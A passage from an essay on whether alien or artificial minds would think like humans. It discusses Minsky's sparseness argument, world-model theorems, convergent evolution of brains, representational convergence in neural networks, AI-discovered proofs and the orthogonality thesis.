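A number system with three signs does exist. Its units are 1, x and x², and multiplying by x turns 1 into x, x into x², and x² back into 1. The three units add up to zero, just as +1 and −1 do in a system with two signs, so 1 + x + x² = 0. Algebraists write this system as R[x]/(1 + x + x²), meaning the polynomials in x with real coefficients, with 1 + x + x² treated as zero. For example, (2 + 3x) times (1 + x) is 2 + 5x + 3x². Two of each unit cancel, which leaves 3x + x².

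The system is consistent, and we can divide by any number except 0, but it is just another way of writing the complex numbers, which we get by adding i, a square root of −1, to the ordinary numbers. The cube of the complex number −1/2 + (√3/2)i is 1, and adding the number to its square and to 1 gives 0, so it obeys both rules for x. If we put it in place of x, each three-signed number becomes a different complex number, no complex number is left over, and all sums and products agree. Minsky mentions the complex numbers as a system with essentially four signs (1, i, −1 and −i), but he seems not to have noticed that they can also be written with three.

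His search would still have failed if he had wanted each number to have a single sign. Then −1 would have to be some positive amount r of one of the three units. Every unit cubed is 1, so this number cubed would be r³, which is positive, but −1 cubed is −1. Adding a fourth unit in the same way makes things worse. If 1 + x + x² + x³ = 0, then (1 + x)(1 + x²) = 0, so two nonzero numbers multiply to give zero, which makes it impossible to divide by either.

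Algebraists have proved that the complex numbers are the only way to extend the real numbers by finitely many new units while keeping all the ordinary rules of addition, multiplication and division. Minsky was wrong about three signs, but this proof strengthens his thesis about arithmetic, because people who try to invent a new kind of number keep arriving at one we already have.

But arithmetic is the only case Minsky works through. He suspects that ideas about objects, causes and goals have the same character, but gives no comparable examples. Some of the economic ideas he hopes to share with aliens look much less rigid. For instance, a debt may or may not carry interest, and it may be cancelled when the debtor dies or pass to her children. Human societies have managed with several combinations of these rules. Minsky himself expects sparseness to fail at some point, since complicated things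 come in many variations.

### When the limits or the problems are different

Minsky's critic also asks about aliens so far beyond us that we can't understand what concerns them. Minsky concedes that communication may then be impossible, and that his arguments may apply only to fairly early stages of mental evolution, when creatures still care about survival, communication and control of the physical world. This is a large concession, since many alien civilisations could be far older than ours. He hopes that advanced aliens will at least still keep accounts of the space and time they use, which could serve as a "universal currency". They probably will, but that would give us little to talk about, since even bacteria have to budget their energy.

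Another objection comes from the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready proved for search methods in the 1990s and Wolpert proved for learning. They show that every method does equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Suppose a creature has seen the sun rise on three mornings. On the fourth, the sun either rises or doesn't. If both possibilities count equally, a creature that expects a sunrise does no better than one that expects darkness. It seems to follow that no way of thinking is better than any other, so evolution would not favour ours.

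But the theorems give equal weight to every possible world, and almost none of these worlds have a pattern to learn, for the same reason that almost no strings have a short program. Evolution happens in a world where the past is a fairly good guide to the future. Legg and Hutter make a similar assumption when they give simpler environments more weight in their measure of intelligence. The theorems do show that limits alone don't favour objects and causes. Minsky's argument also depends on the world having regularities, as he grants when he says that memory and learning help only where relations are partly predictable. Aliens in our Galaxy presumably live in such a world, since the laws of physics seem to be the same everywhere we look.

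Griffiths (2020), in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations*, agrees with Minsky that limits shape minds, but draws almost the opposite conclusion. People have one lifetime to learn in and one brain to think with, and they can't copy one brain's contents into another. Griffiths uses these limits to explain why people learn from few examples, break problems into parts, and need teaching and language. If he is right, minds with other limits should lack some of these traits.

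Machines already have different limits from people. A person learns from less than a million hours of experience, while GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, trained on over 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Griffiths compares that to over 5,000 years of continuous speech. Engineers can also copy what one machine has learned directly into another.

Minsky lists seven things he expects intelligent aliens to use, starting with subgoals and including memory, planning and self-awareness. Griffiths denies that intelligence requires subgoals, because a system with enough computation can plan all the way to the final goal. Go experts have found some moves by AI systems alien because they couldn't see what the moves were for. Griffiths explains that such a system picks a move because it is likely to give a small advantage many steps later, even if it achieves nothing specific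 before then.

His other example is Rubik's cube. The fastest human solvers use about 50 moves. They memorise a few dozen to a few hundred short sequences and work through stages, such as completing one side. Computer analysis has shown that 20 moves are always enough. But Griffiths describes the result as a gigantic lookup table with little structure, whereas a human method fits in a booklet.

The cube also shows why limits are hard to escape. It has about 43 quintillion positions, so a complete table would be impractical even for most computers. A program by Herbert Kociemba instead brings the cube into a restricted set of positions, then solves it from there. Reaching that set is a subgoal, though a different one from completing a side.

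Minsky seems right that any physical mind will sometimes have to break problems up, and Griffiths seems right that how often it does so depends on how much computation it has. This counts against Minsky's hopes of conversation, because a mind with a million times our capacity might use subgoals only on problems far too hard for us, and solve in a single step the ones we could discuss with it.

Griffiths describes a machine that would face all of our limits at once, a space probe working alone. It has little power, must act in time and can exchange little data with home, so he expects it to have some of our characteristics. The same might be true of an old civilisation spread over several stars, because even if its members could copy their minds, the copies would take years to arrive.

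### What capable agents must have learned

Not everyone accepts Minsky's starting point, that a capable animal must represent its situation. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model, so a system can do without an internal one and keep looking and reacting instead. Against this view, many people have cited a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby as proof that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) point out in *General agents contain world models* that the theorem would count a controller as a model even if it always did the same thing. Two recent theorems give stronger support to the claim that capable agents need internal models.

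In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that an agent must have learned a causal model if it keeps making good decisions when conditions change. A causal model predicts what would happen if somebody changed one thing, as well as which things tend to occur together.

The proof idea works in a small example. A farmer decides each night whether to move her sheep off a field that may flood. She scores 1 if she moves them and it floods, or if she leaves them and it stays dry, and 0 otherwise. The field often floods when the sluice gate is open, but heavy rain could be causing both. We want to find out from her decisions alone what she has learned about the gate.

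We tell the farmer that somebody will open the gate tonight with probability q, and that otherwise pumps will keep the field dry. Let p be the probability of a flood if somebody opens the gate. She scores qp on average if she moves the sheep and 1 − qp if she leaves them. If she always makes the better choice, she leaves the sheep when q is low and moves them once qp reaches 1/2. If she switches at q = 0.625, p must be 0.8. We can find the probability of a flood with the gate closed in the same way, this time with deliberate flooding as the alternative. If that probability is 0.1, the gate affects flooding. Richens and Everitt vary the conditions in this way for one variable after another, and so recover the whole network of causes that matter to the score.

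The theorem assumes that the agent does well after any change in a large set, which includes fixing, shifting or flipping the value of any relevant variable, and any random mixture of such changes. It also assumes that the agent knows which change has occurred, though an agent that has to find this out needs at least as much knowledge. The best decision must depend on the state of the world, and the decision must not affect the conditions that determine the score, just as moving sheep doesn't affect the rain. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a follow-up paper that extends the result to cases without this last restriction. The theorem also has exceptions in environments where the numbers happen to balance exactly, but an environment picked at random has zero probability of being one of these. If the agent makes small mistakes, the model we can recover from its choices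 is only approximate and may miss weak causes.

Richens and colleagues' 2025 theorem concerns an agent that can pursue many goals in one unchanging environment. The environment has finitely many states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it can get from any state to any other. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability P. The agent receives goals with up to n steps, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between such sequences. On every goal it must succeed at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. Richens and colleagues prove that we can then work out each P from the agent's choices, with an error of at most

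√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals of up to 100 steps, and about a tenth of that for goals of up to 10,000 steps. An agent that can carry out long plans must therefore have learned a great deal about what its actions do.

To illustrate the proof, suppose that a lever opens a door 70% of the time. We ask a robot to pull it ten times and let it choose between two goals, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. If each option starts with a different first move, we can see which one the robot picks. A good robot picks "more than r" when r is 0 and switches to "at most r" when r reaches 7, the median number of openings. From this we can tell that the lever works between about 65% and 74% of the time, and with more pulls we can narrow the range.

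Agents that only care about the next step are exempt. To open the door immediately, a robot with two levers only needs to know which one is more likely to work. It would choose the same lever whether the chances were 70% and 20% or 90% and 80%, so its choices don't reveal the probabilities. Brooks could therefore still be right about creatures that only react.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of their method on agents in random environments with 20 states. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the method still recovered fairly accurate models as long as the agents did well on average.

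The 2024 theorem supports Minsky's claim that intelligent aliens will have something that functions like our idea of cause. The 2025 theorem supports his claim about planning, since he thought the most powerful discoveries a mind can make are those that let it predict the results of a chain of actions before it acts. The 2025 theorem requires an agent to have less causal knowledge than the 2024 theorem does. Suppose opening a gate makes a water gauge rise and a field flood at the same moment. To reach its goals, an agent only has to predict both effects. Only an agent that has to cope with somebody tampering with the gauge needs to know whether the gauge affects the flood.

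Both theorems apply to every agent that performs well enough, however it works inside, including Block's table machine. If its table covered enough goals, we could extract a model of the world from it, although the machine would never reason about anything. Richens and colleagues state that they prove only that the agent's behaviour encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. The theorems also don't show that aliens would use subgoals, because the steps are part of the tasks the agent receives, and it may complete them by any method.

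Neither proof relies on limits of space, time or materials, so Minsky's economics argument still adds something to them. In a world with 50 features that can each be present or absent, a table giving the chance of moving from each state to each possible next state after a single action would need about 10^30 entries. No brain could hold that, so a real agent has to compress what it knows. Describing the world in terms of objects and causes is a good way to do this, but nobody has proved that it is the only way.

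*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) extends these results to agents that act partly at random, perform well only on average and can't see the whole state of the world. Such agents need memory, because two situations can look the same now but have different pasts that call for opposite decisions, and an agent that can't tell them apart will get at least one wrong. Nayebi also proves that if two agents do almost perfectly on the same tasks and remember only what they need, their memories must draw the same distinctions, though the labels may differ.

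That is close to what Minsky hoped for, but it holds only for distinctions that the tasks require. Two species that solved different problems could have quite different memories, and how much their problems overlap is a question about evolution rather than mathematics.

None of these theorems shows whether such an agent has experiences. Nayebi argues that agents whose circumstances keep changing need lasting internal states that work somewhat like moods, and describes this as a claim about how the agent is organised, not about what it feels.

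## Do separately developed minds converge? Evidence from animals and neural networks

Two species will need the same distinctions only if they have to solve the same problems. Distantly related animals give some idea of how often that happens on one planet, and separately trained neural networks provide a second kind of evidence.

### Would evolution take the same course twice?

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould thought that evolution wouldn't repeat itself. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he wrote about the fossils of the Burgess Shale in Canada, which preserve sea animals from about 500 million years ago, many of them unlike anything alive today. He asked readers to imagine rewinding the history of life to that time like a tape, erasing everything that came later and letting it run again. If every replay resembled the original, what happened more or less had to happen. According to *A network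 analysis of early arthropod evolution*, Gould suspected that the survivors owed their survival to accidents, such as environmental catastrophes, rather than better anatomy. *Convergence and parallelism in the evolution of plant metabolism* quotes his forecast for a million replays: "I doubt that anything like Homo sapiens would ever evolve again".

Biologists call this dependence on accidents contingency. The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, who also worked on the Burgess Shale, came to the opposite view. In *Evolution*, he argues that evolution is remarkably predictable, mainly because separate lineages so often arrive at the same solution, a pattern called convergence (Conway Morris, 2010). Octopuses and vertebrates, for example, separately evolved eyes that work like a camera. *Ecology drives the degree of convergence in the gene expression* reports his comparison of evolution to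 a drop of water that runs downhill and inevitably ends up in the ocean. He thinks life on Earth has a limited number of niches, each with a limited number of engineering solutions.

The philosopher Rachell Powell, in a 2026 interview with the physicist Sean Carroll for the podcast *Mindscape*, objected to just counting repetitions, because whether a repetition counts against Gould depends on what caused it. For example, if fish from the same sea colonise two lakes and both populations lose their armour, the reason may be that armour is useless in any lake. But both populations may instead have inherited a gene that is easy to disable, which made losing armour the change most readily available to them. In that case we would learn something about this kind of fish from the repetition, but very little about lakes.

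The second explanation is often correct. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* (Orgogozo, 2015) describes a survey of genetic differences among animals, plants and yeasts, which found that similar traits had often evolved in separate groups through independent mutations in the same genes. An alien wouldn't have those genes, so this kind of predictability applies only to life related to us. Some biologists use "parallelism" for repeated evolution from similar starting points and "convergence" only for lineages that started out different, as in *Convergent and parallel evolution in life habit of the scallops*. For a question about aliens, we want examples of convergence in this narrower sense, from starting points as far apart as possible.

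### Bird brains and mammal brains

Birds and mammals are a fairly good test, since their last common ancestor was a lizard-like animal that lived about 320 million years ago. Ravens plan for the future, crows count and use tools, and chickadees keep track of tens of thousands of hidden seeds. The neuroscientist Onur Güntürkün says in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) that a bird with a 10-gram brain does pretty much the same as a chimpanzee with a 400-gram brain.

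Mammals do much of their thinking with the neocortex, an outer sheet of brain tissue with six layers. Birds instead have clusters of neurons with no obvious order, and for decades anatomists took this to mean that birds act mostly on reflex. In the 1960s Harvey Karten traced the connections in a region of the bird brain called the dorsal ventricular ridge and found circuits like those in the neocortex. He concluded that birds and mammals had inherited these circuits from their common ancestor. Luis Puelles later compared embryos and found that the ridge and the neocortex grow from different parts of the embryonic brain. He concluded that the two had evolved separately.

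Three papers in *Science* in February 2025 brought the two kinds of evidence together. In *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025) studied how sensory circuits form in chicks, mice and geckos. All three animals have a circuit in which one station receives signals from the senses, a second combines them, and a third sends the result to other parts of the brain. To find out when each neuron formed, the researchers injected chick embryos at different ages with a chemical that newly forming cells take up.

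The neurons that receive signals from the senses are among the first to form in the chick's ridge, but in the mouse's cortex other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse combine signals, while the last to form in that part of the chick's ridge don't join the circuit. The two circuits also grow from different regions of the embryo's brain. The region that becomes the ridge in a chick mainly becomes part of the amygdala and the area that processes smell in a mouse. Because the finished circuits work alike but develop at different times, in different orders and in different places, Rueda-Alaña and colleagues conclude that they evolved separately.

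But both lineages inherited some features from a common ancestor. Neurons that excite other neurons have diverged a great deal between birds and mammals, while neurons that inhibit others have hardly changed. The second paper, *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, likewise found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles. The third, *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium*, compared the stretches of DNA that control which genes are active in each type of cell. These were very similar for inhibitory neurons, but the similarity varied among excitatory ones.

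Experts still disagree about how to describe this. Maria Tosches, who studies how vertebrate brains develop, told Quanta Magazine that Puelles was right, while Güntürkün thinks the results fit Karten's ideas better. Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, offers a comparison that may explain how they could both have a point. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), he likens the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which evolved separately but from front legs that both groups had inherited. Birds and mammals likewise seem to have evolved similar circuits separately from some of the same inherited parts. This makes them related lineages in Powell's sense, so the evidence for convergence is weaker.

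The papers compared brain wiring in chicks, mice and geckos, so the resemblance they found is at most one of method. A circuit that takes in signals, combines them and sends out a result is also so general that we might expect it in almost anything that responds to its surroundings. And if geckos have the circuit too, it can't be enough to make an animal as clever as a crow. There is much better evidence that crows and chimpanzees solve similar problems than that they solve them in the same way.

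### Octopuses and bees

Insects also fly, and their wings don't come from front legs. The octopus is the closest equivalent among minds, because its ancestors separated from ours more than 550 million years ago, before either lineage had anything like a modern brain. Octopuses escape from aquarium tanks, solve puzzles, unscrew the lids of jars and carry shells to use as shields. Most of their neurons are in their arms. Tosches says that vertebrates have few options for building an intelligent brain, but that outside the vertebrates "it's a wild west".

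The octopus therefore resembles us in some of the problems it can solve, though its brain looks nothing like ours except that both are made of neurons. Researchers don't yet know whether it solves those problems the way we do, because they know much less about octopus circuits than about those of mice. Even this case isn't fully independent, since octopuses and people are both animals that move about on the same planet and use the same general type of cell. A mind without neurons, such as the ocean in *Solaris*, differs more from an octopus than we do.

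Powell gives a more surprising example in the interview with Carroll. Bees can apparently learn the concepts of same and different from shapes and then apply them to smells. Powell also argues that bees perceive a single scene with objects at different places in it, much as we do. If so, arthropods and vertebrates developed similar concepts separately. This gives some support to Minsky's view that capable minds will divide the world into objects, at least for creatures that have to find food and avoid predators. Powell adds that scientists can't yet tell what any of this feels like to a bee.

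The repeated evolution of intelligence is also better evidence of how common it is than our own existence. We could only ask the question on a planet where intelligence had evolved, so the fact that it evolved here once is no evidence of how common it is. But we could have asked even if no other animal were clever, so the separate evolution of brains in arthropods, vertebrates and the octopus lineage is some evidence.

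Powell doesn't extend this argument to everything about human minds. Only humans have a strongly cumulative culture, in which each generation keeps the inventions of the last and improves on them. On Powell's account, our ancestors had large brains, nimble hands and close cooperation for hundreds of thousands of years before their technology began to advance rapidly, and for 99% of our history we had about as much effect on our surroundings as other social carnivores. Without cumulative culture, a species has to reinvent everything in each generation and won't build a radio telescope. If cumulative culture was an accident, clever aliens may be fairly common and the spacefaring ones that Minsky had in mind very rare. Since it has happened only once, however, we can't tell whether it was an accident or something that usually takes a long time.

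### The Platonic representation hypothesis

With neural networks, researchers can do what Gould could only imagine, which is to start again with a different design or different data and see whether the result is the same. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks' internal representations converge as the networks get better. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's story of prisoners who see only the shadows of real things on a cave wall. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are different shadows of the same world. Huh and colleagues suggested that a network that gets good enough at predicting either will form the same internal representation of that world. They found that the representations in vision models and language models became more alike as the models became more capable.

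Two models are "alike" here to the extent that their internal representations place the same items close together. Suppose we show a vision model 1,000 photographs and give a language model their captions. For one item, a ferry, we list the ten other items whose representations are closest to the ferry's in each model. If six items appear on both lists, the overlap is 0.6. The models' score is the average overlap across all 1,000 items. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01, because each list would contain ten random items out of 999.

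A second measure, called centred kernel alignment or CKA, compares everything at once. We make a table for each model that shows how similar each item is to every other, then calculate how well the two tables match. If each row of X holds one model's activity for one item, and Y holds the other model's, with the average activity subtracted from both, then

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖),

where the bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two tables are the same apart from their overall scale.

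Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that large networks can get high similarity scores by chance. For measures like CKA, the score of two unrelated networks grows with the number of units in a layer divided by the number of items. Bigger networks have wider layers, so they score higher even if they have nothing in common. They also have more layers, and because researchers seldom know which ones to compare, they usually try every pair and report the best match. Two networks with 30 layers each provide 900 pairs, so the best match will have a high score even if the similarities are due to chance.

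Their remedy is to shuffle the items, so that one model's ferry is paired with the other model's teapot, and to repeat the whole calculation many times, including the choice of the best pair of layers. This shows how high a score can get when there is no real relationship. If the original score is 0.5 and shuffled scores rarely exceed 0.4, the corrected score is (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. After this correction, the trend towards greater similarity in CKA and other global measures largely disappeared. The overlap between lists of neighbours remained, although the distances to those neighbours differed between models.

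Gröger and colleagues concluded that networks converge only on local relationships. In *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, You, Jang and colleagues (2026) think this mixes up two differences, because the neighbour lists are local and ignore distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. They therefore devised a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, they find the set of links with the smallest total length that connects all the items, then count how many links two models share. This agreement also survived the correction, and generally grew as models became more capable. When they required the lengths of the links to match as well, both the agreement and the trend weakened.

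So different networks agree about which things go together, but agree much less about how similar those things are. Their concepts are partly alike, and the photographs and captions they learn from make it hard to say why. People took the photographs, usually of things that interest people, and wrote the captions. A caption that mentions a ferry but not the shape of the clouds divides the scene in a human way. Two models that learn from this material could agree because both have found the structure of the world, as Huh and colleagues suggest, or because both have learned how people divide it up.

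This problem applies a little less to networks that predict physical events. In *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict what happens next in five simulated environments, such as a maze or a heap of loose grains. The networks had the same design but received their visual input from different ready-made vision models. Early in training, their representations usually became less alike than the visual inputs, but with more training they often became more alike again. A network that received its input from ResNet, an older type of vision model with a different design, never clearly converged with the rest.

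Poor performance alone does not seem to explain why ResNet's network failed to converge. It was the worst at most of the tasks, but in the maze it reached the goal 76% of the time, slightly more often than three of the networks that had converged, and its representations were still unlike the others'. That suggests that a network's representations depend on its design as well as on the world. An alien brain could differ from ours in design far more than ResNet differs from its successors.

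Human brains, by comparison, are very alike. Marcos-Manchón, Jha and Fuentemilla (2026), in *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain*, used brain scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs. They learned to translate one person's pattern of responses into another's without using any photograph that both had seen. On 515 new photographs, the translation picked out the right one 78% of the time on average. But all eight people belong to one species, so similar brains could explain this result as well as a shared world could.

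### Agreeing on the question but not on the answer

Two minds might represent a problem in the same way but solve it differently. Usama and Chang (2026) tested this in *Convergence Without Understanding* by giving 16 language models 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For each model, they looked for the first layer at which a simple detector could predict, better than chance, whether the model would answer correctly. They took this as the point where the model starts to settle on an answer. The average CKA, a measure of how similar the models' representations are, was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it.

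Usama and Chang conclude that the models take in problems in similar ways but don't share strategies for solving them. Their control casts doubt on the first claim. Untrained networks, whose connections are still random, had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, while trained ones had only 0.612. A high CKA therefore needn't reflect anything the models have learned. This fits what Gröger and colleagues found, because each layer in these models has well over a thousand units, and the study used only 800 problems.

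The drop to 0.274 is harder to explain away, since a model's layers generally all have the same width. But it may not reflect a difference in reasoning. The last layers prepare the next piece of text, and the models divide text into pieces differently, so these layers would have to differ even if the models had solved the problem in the same way. All the measurements were also taken after a model had read the question but before it had written anything, so they miss much of the reasoning of a model that works through a problem in writing.

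Over all the problems, models were more alike on those that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most of them solved (0.830). The lists of nearest neighbours, which chance affects much less, showed the same pattern. Perhaps models can solve a common-sense question in many ways, but all fall back on the same vague representation when they can't solve it.

The pattern reversed only in mathematics, where the models' CKA similarity was 0.89 on the problems they solved and 0.76 on those they failed. Usama and Chang suggest that arithmetic has few correct methods, so models that succeed have to work in similar ways. Minsky's sparseness argument would lead us to expect this. But Usama and Chang proposed their explanation after seeing the result, and they say it needs independent testing. CKA also rises when a group contains fewer problems, so group size might account for part of the difference.

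These models were small even when they were new. Most had between 1.5 and 14 billion adjustable connections, and the best of the 16 got 80% of the problems right. Much more capable models may have converged further, or they may have found methods that small ones can't use. All 16 learned from human writing, including many worked solutions to school mathematics, so we'd expect them to agree on arithmetic anyway.

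### Adding on a clock face

Researchers can remove the influence of human text by training a small network only on sums. They often use modular addition, such as sums on a 12-hour clock, where 4 + 11 = 3. The training data contains example sums with their answers, but no instructions for adding.

In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described two methods that such networks learn. In both, the network places the numbers around a circle. With the clock method, it adds the angles. It turns by 4 hours and then by another 11, and finishes at 3. To do this, a network has to multiply quantities that come from the two numbers, because

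cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b.

The pizza method avoids this multiplication by finding the point halfway between the two numbers, inside the circle. For 1 + 2, this point is in the direction of half past one, and for 7 + 8, it is in the direction of half past seven. Both points lie on the same straight line, on opposite sides of the centre. The halfway point of every other pair that adds up to 3 on the clock, such as 4 and 11, is also on that line. Each possible answer has its own line, like the cuts across a pizza, so the network only has to identify which line the point is on.

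With only one circle, the pizza method fails for numbers that are opposite each other. The halfway point between 3 and 9 is the centre of the clock, and so is the halfway point between 6 and 12, but 3 + 9 is 12 and 6 + 12 is 6. All the cuts meet at the centre, so that point doesn't identify the right answer. The network therefore uses several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that pairs opposite each other on one circle are closer together on another. Which method a network learned depended largely on its design, particularly whether it could adjust its attention to each number.

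Zhong and colleagues presented this as a warning that similar networks can solve even a simple problem in different ways. Two years later, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argued in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) that these ways are all versions of a single method. They compare this method to the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose the answer to a sum on the 12-hour clock is divisible by 3 and has a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. The first clue narrows the answer to 3, 6, 9 or 12, and the second to 3, 7 or 11, so the answer must be 3. On their account, each group of neurons provides a rough clue of this kind, and the network combines the clues until only one answer is left.

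If McCracken and colleagues are right, both descriptions can be true, because the networks get each clue in different ways but use the clues in the same way. Whether two minds share a method therefore depends on how much detail we include in the method, and people who disagree about whether aliens would think as we do may have different levels of detail in mind.

Claude 3.5 Haiku's way of adding 36 and 59 loosely resembles the small networks' method, since it combines a rough estimate with the last digit. Nobody has shown that the algorithms are the same, and Haiku is a far larger network with a different task. But both learned to add by combining partial information about the answer instead of using the method taught in schools, which Haiku could recite and the small networks had never been shown. People sometimes add this way too. Someone checking a bill quickly may think that 36 plus 59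 is a bit over 90 and must end in 5.

### Teaching grandmasters what a machine discovered

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself. It started with the rules, which people invented, but had no human games to imitate. It became far stronger than any human, so we can ask whether it found ideas that humans lack and, if so, whether humans can learn them.

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap* (*PNAS*, 2025), Lisa Schut and colleagues looked for patterns in AlphaZero's internal activity that separated the lines of play it chose from those it rejected. They kept only patterns that were typical of AlphaZero's games but not of human ones, and that a weaker version of the program could learn from examples, improving its play. Four grandmasters then tried to find the best move in positions that illustrated these patterns, saw what AlphaZero would have played,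 and tried new positions of the same kind. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set.

The patterns had no names, and nobody explained them in words, so the grandmasters had to work out the idea from examples. The concepts were new to some of the best players in the world, but those players could learn them, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes to learn from a mind with a different history. The result also bears on the xeno-representations that Pierucci and colleagues imagine, which people could locate but never adequately interpret. Here researchers located the patterns before anyone understood them, and the grandmasters at least began to understand them afterward.

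This evidence is limited. The study had only four players, and some of their improvement may have come from practice with an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. More importantly, the second test removed any pattern that a weaker program couldn't learn. This made sense for a study about teaching, but it means we can't use the study to estimate how much of AlphaZero's knowledge would be impossible to teach. The players also learned to choose better moves, but they could have done so using an idea of their own that happens to agree with AlphaZero's in those positions.

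### Can people follow the proofs?

Mathematics is a harder test of understanding than chess, because a proof is supposed to show why something is true. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, note that AI models can find proofs without working as human mathematicians usually do, who might test some special cases and then generalise from them. The models can do this even though they learned from proofs that people found in that way. Klowden and Tao expect the ability to prove theorems to become increasingly separate from the reasoning that people need to discover and understand the proofs. Experienced mathematicians also judge an argument by whether it shows which steps matter most, and a correct proof may not show this.

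The Jacobian conjecture shows how much harder it can be to find an answer than to check one. It concerns maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends the point (x, y) to (x + y², y). Another polynomial map undoes this one by subtracting the square of the second number from the first. A map's Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches or shrinks space near each point, and in this example it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture was that whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the first.

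By July 2026, a counterexample found with the help of Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. Checking the counterexample only requires calculating its Jacobian determinant and finding two different points that the map sends to the same place, which means the map has no inverse. In the blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026), Terence Tao notes that it is extremely quick to verify but highly unlikely to turn up in a brute-force search. Anyone who does the calculation will agree that the conjecture is false, but will still want to know what makes this map special among the countless others. Tao calls his attempt to work that out a digestion, and the child at the chessboard couldn't digest the checkmate in this sense, even with a complete explanation of it.

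A second case, which went faster, concerns the logic problem 3-SAT. The task is to assign "true" or "false" to each of n variables so as to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three variables. There are 2ⁿ possible combinations. According to the Exponential Time Hypothesis, even the best method needs time that grows exponentially with n. OpenAI's AI refuted this hypothesis in October 2026 with a computer-checked proof. Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

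Simplifying a proof requires seeing which parts are unnecessary, so those researchers must have understood a good deal of it. They may have used AI, and a proof is much easier to improve once you know that the statement is true. Still, the first proof evidently didn't depend on a way of thinking that people can't share. People could reach the same result by a route that suited them better, just as Haiku and a schoolchild both arrive at 95.

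We should expect people to understand proofs from models that learned their mathematics from us. These models started with our definitions, notation and published proofs, and their trainers rewarded answers that other people or their software could check. That process is unlikely to produce a proof that depends on ideas no human could follow, even if such proofs exist. We would learn more about alien mathematicians if a system that had never read any human mathematics proved something new and people could understand that proof too.

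## Does being intelligent settle what a mind wants?

An alien might understand all our mathematical proofs and have no wish to prove anything itself. This matters for Fermi's paradox because predictions that advanced minds will stop communicating, withdraw into simulations or lose their intelligence depend on assumptions about what those minds want.

### Any goal with any intelligence

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps with other goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. For example, a highly intelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on a Philippine island.

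Bostrom claims that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any goal, not that all combinations are equally likely. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for exceptions, since a very simple mind may have no room for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. He would not be surprised if evolved aliens cared about food, injury and offspring, or if social ones resented free-riders, but a machine need not care about any of these.

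The thesis draws support from David Hume, who held that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Knowing that there is a bakery around the corner sends you there only if you want bread. If Hume was right, a mind could improve its beliefs forever without acquiring a new final goal. Bostrom's thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong and some beliefs do motivate by themselves, because a mind might have other desires strong enough to override them, or be highly intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. It might also work so differently from us that it has nothing we would call a belief or a desire.

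Armstrong's *General Purpose Intelligence* defends a narrower version of the thesis, partly by pointing to AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal agent. AIXI pursues whatever reward we specify, and it is designed so that no agent could score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence. No computer could run AIXI, so Armstrong also argues that physically possible agents could combine great intelligence with arbitrary goals.

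### Could reason alone supply an aim?

Immanuel Kant thought that moral law binds anyone who acts for reasons, whatever they want. In one of his examples, a man borrows money by promising to repay it, though he knows he can't. If everyone in need did the same, nobody would believe such promises, so he can't consistently want everyone to act as he does.

A mind that wants only paperclips could deny that it must follow only rules it would want everyone to follow. Christine Korsgaard's *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) tries to show that such a mind would still have to value others. It argues that when we act for a reason, we treat our ends as worth pursuing because we chose them. We must therefore value our own capacity to choose, and consistency requires us to value it in others too. The argument is powerful because it starts from something that every deliberating agent supposedly does.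 But people value their own children without valuing everybody's children equally, and a mind might value its own capacity to choose in the same way. David Enoch's "Agency, Shmagency" (2006) raises a deeper problem. A being might plan and act much as we do, and presumably even build starships, without meeting the philosopher's definition of an agent or seeing any reason to start meeting it.

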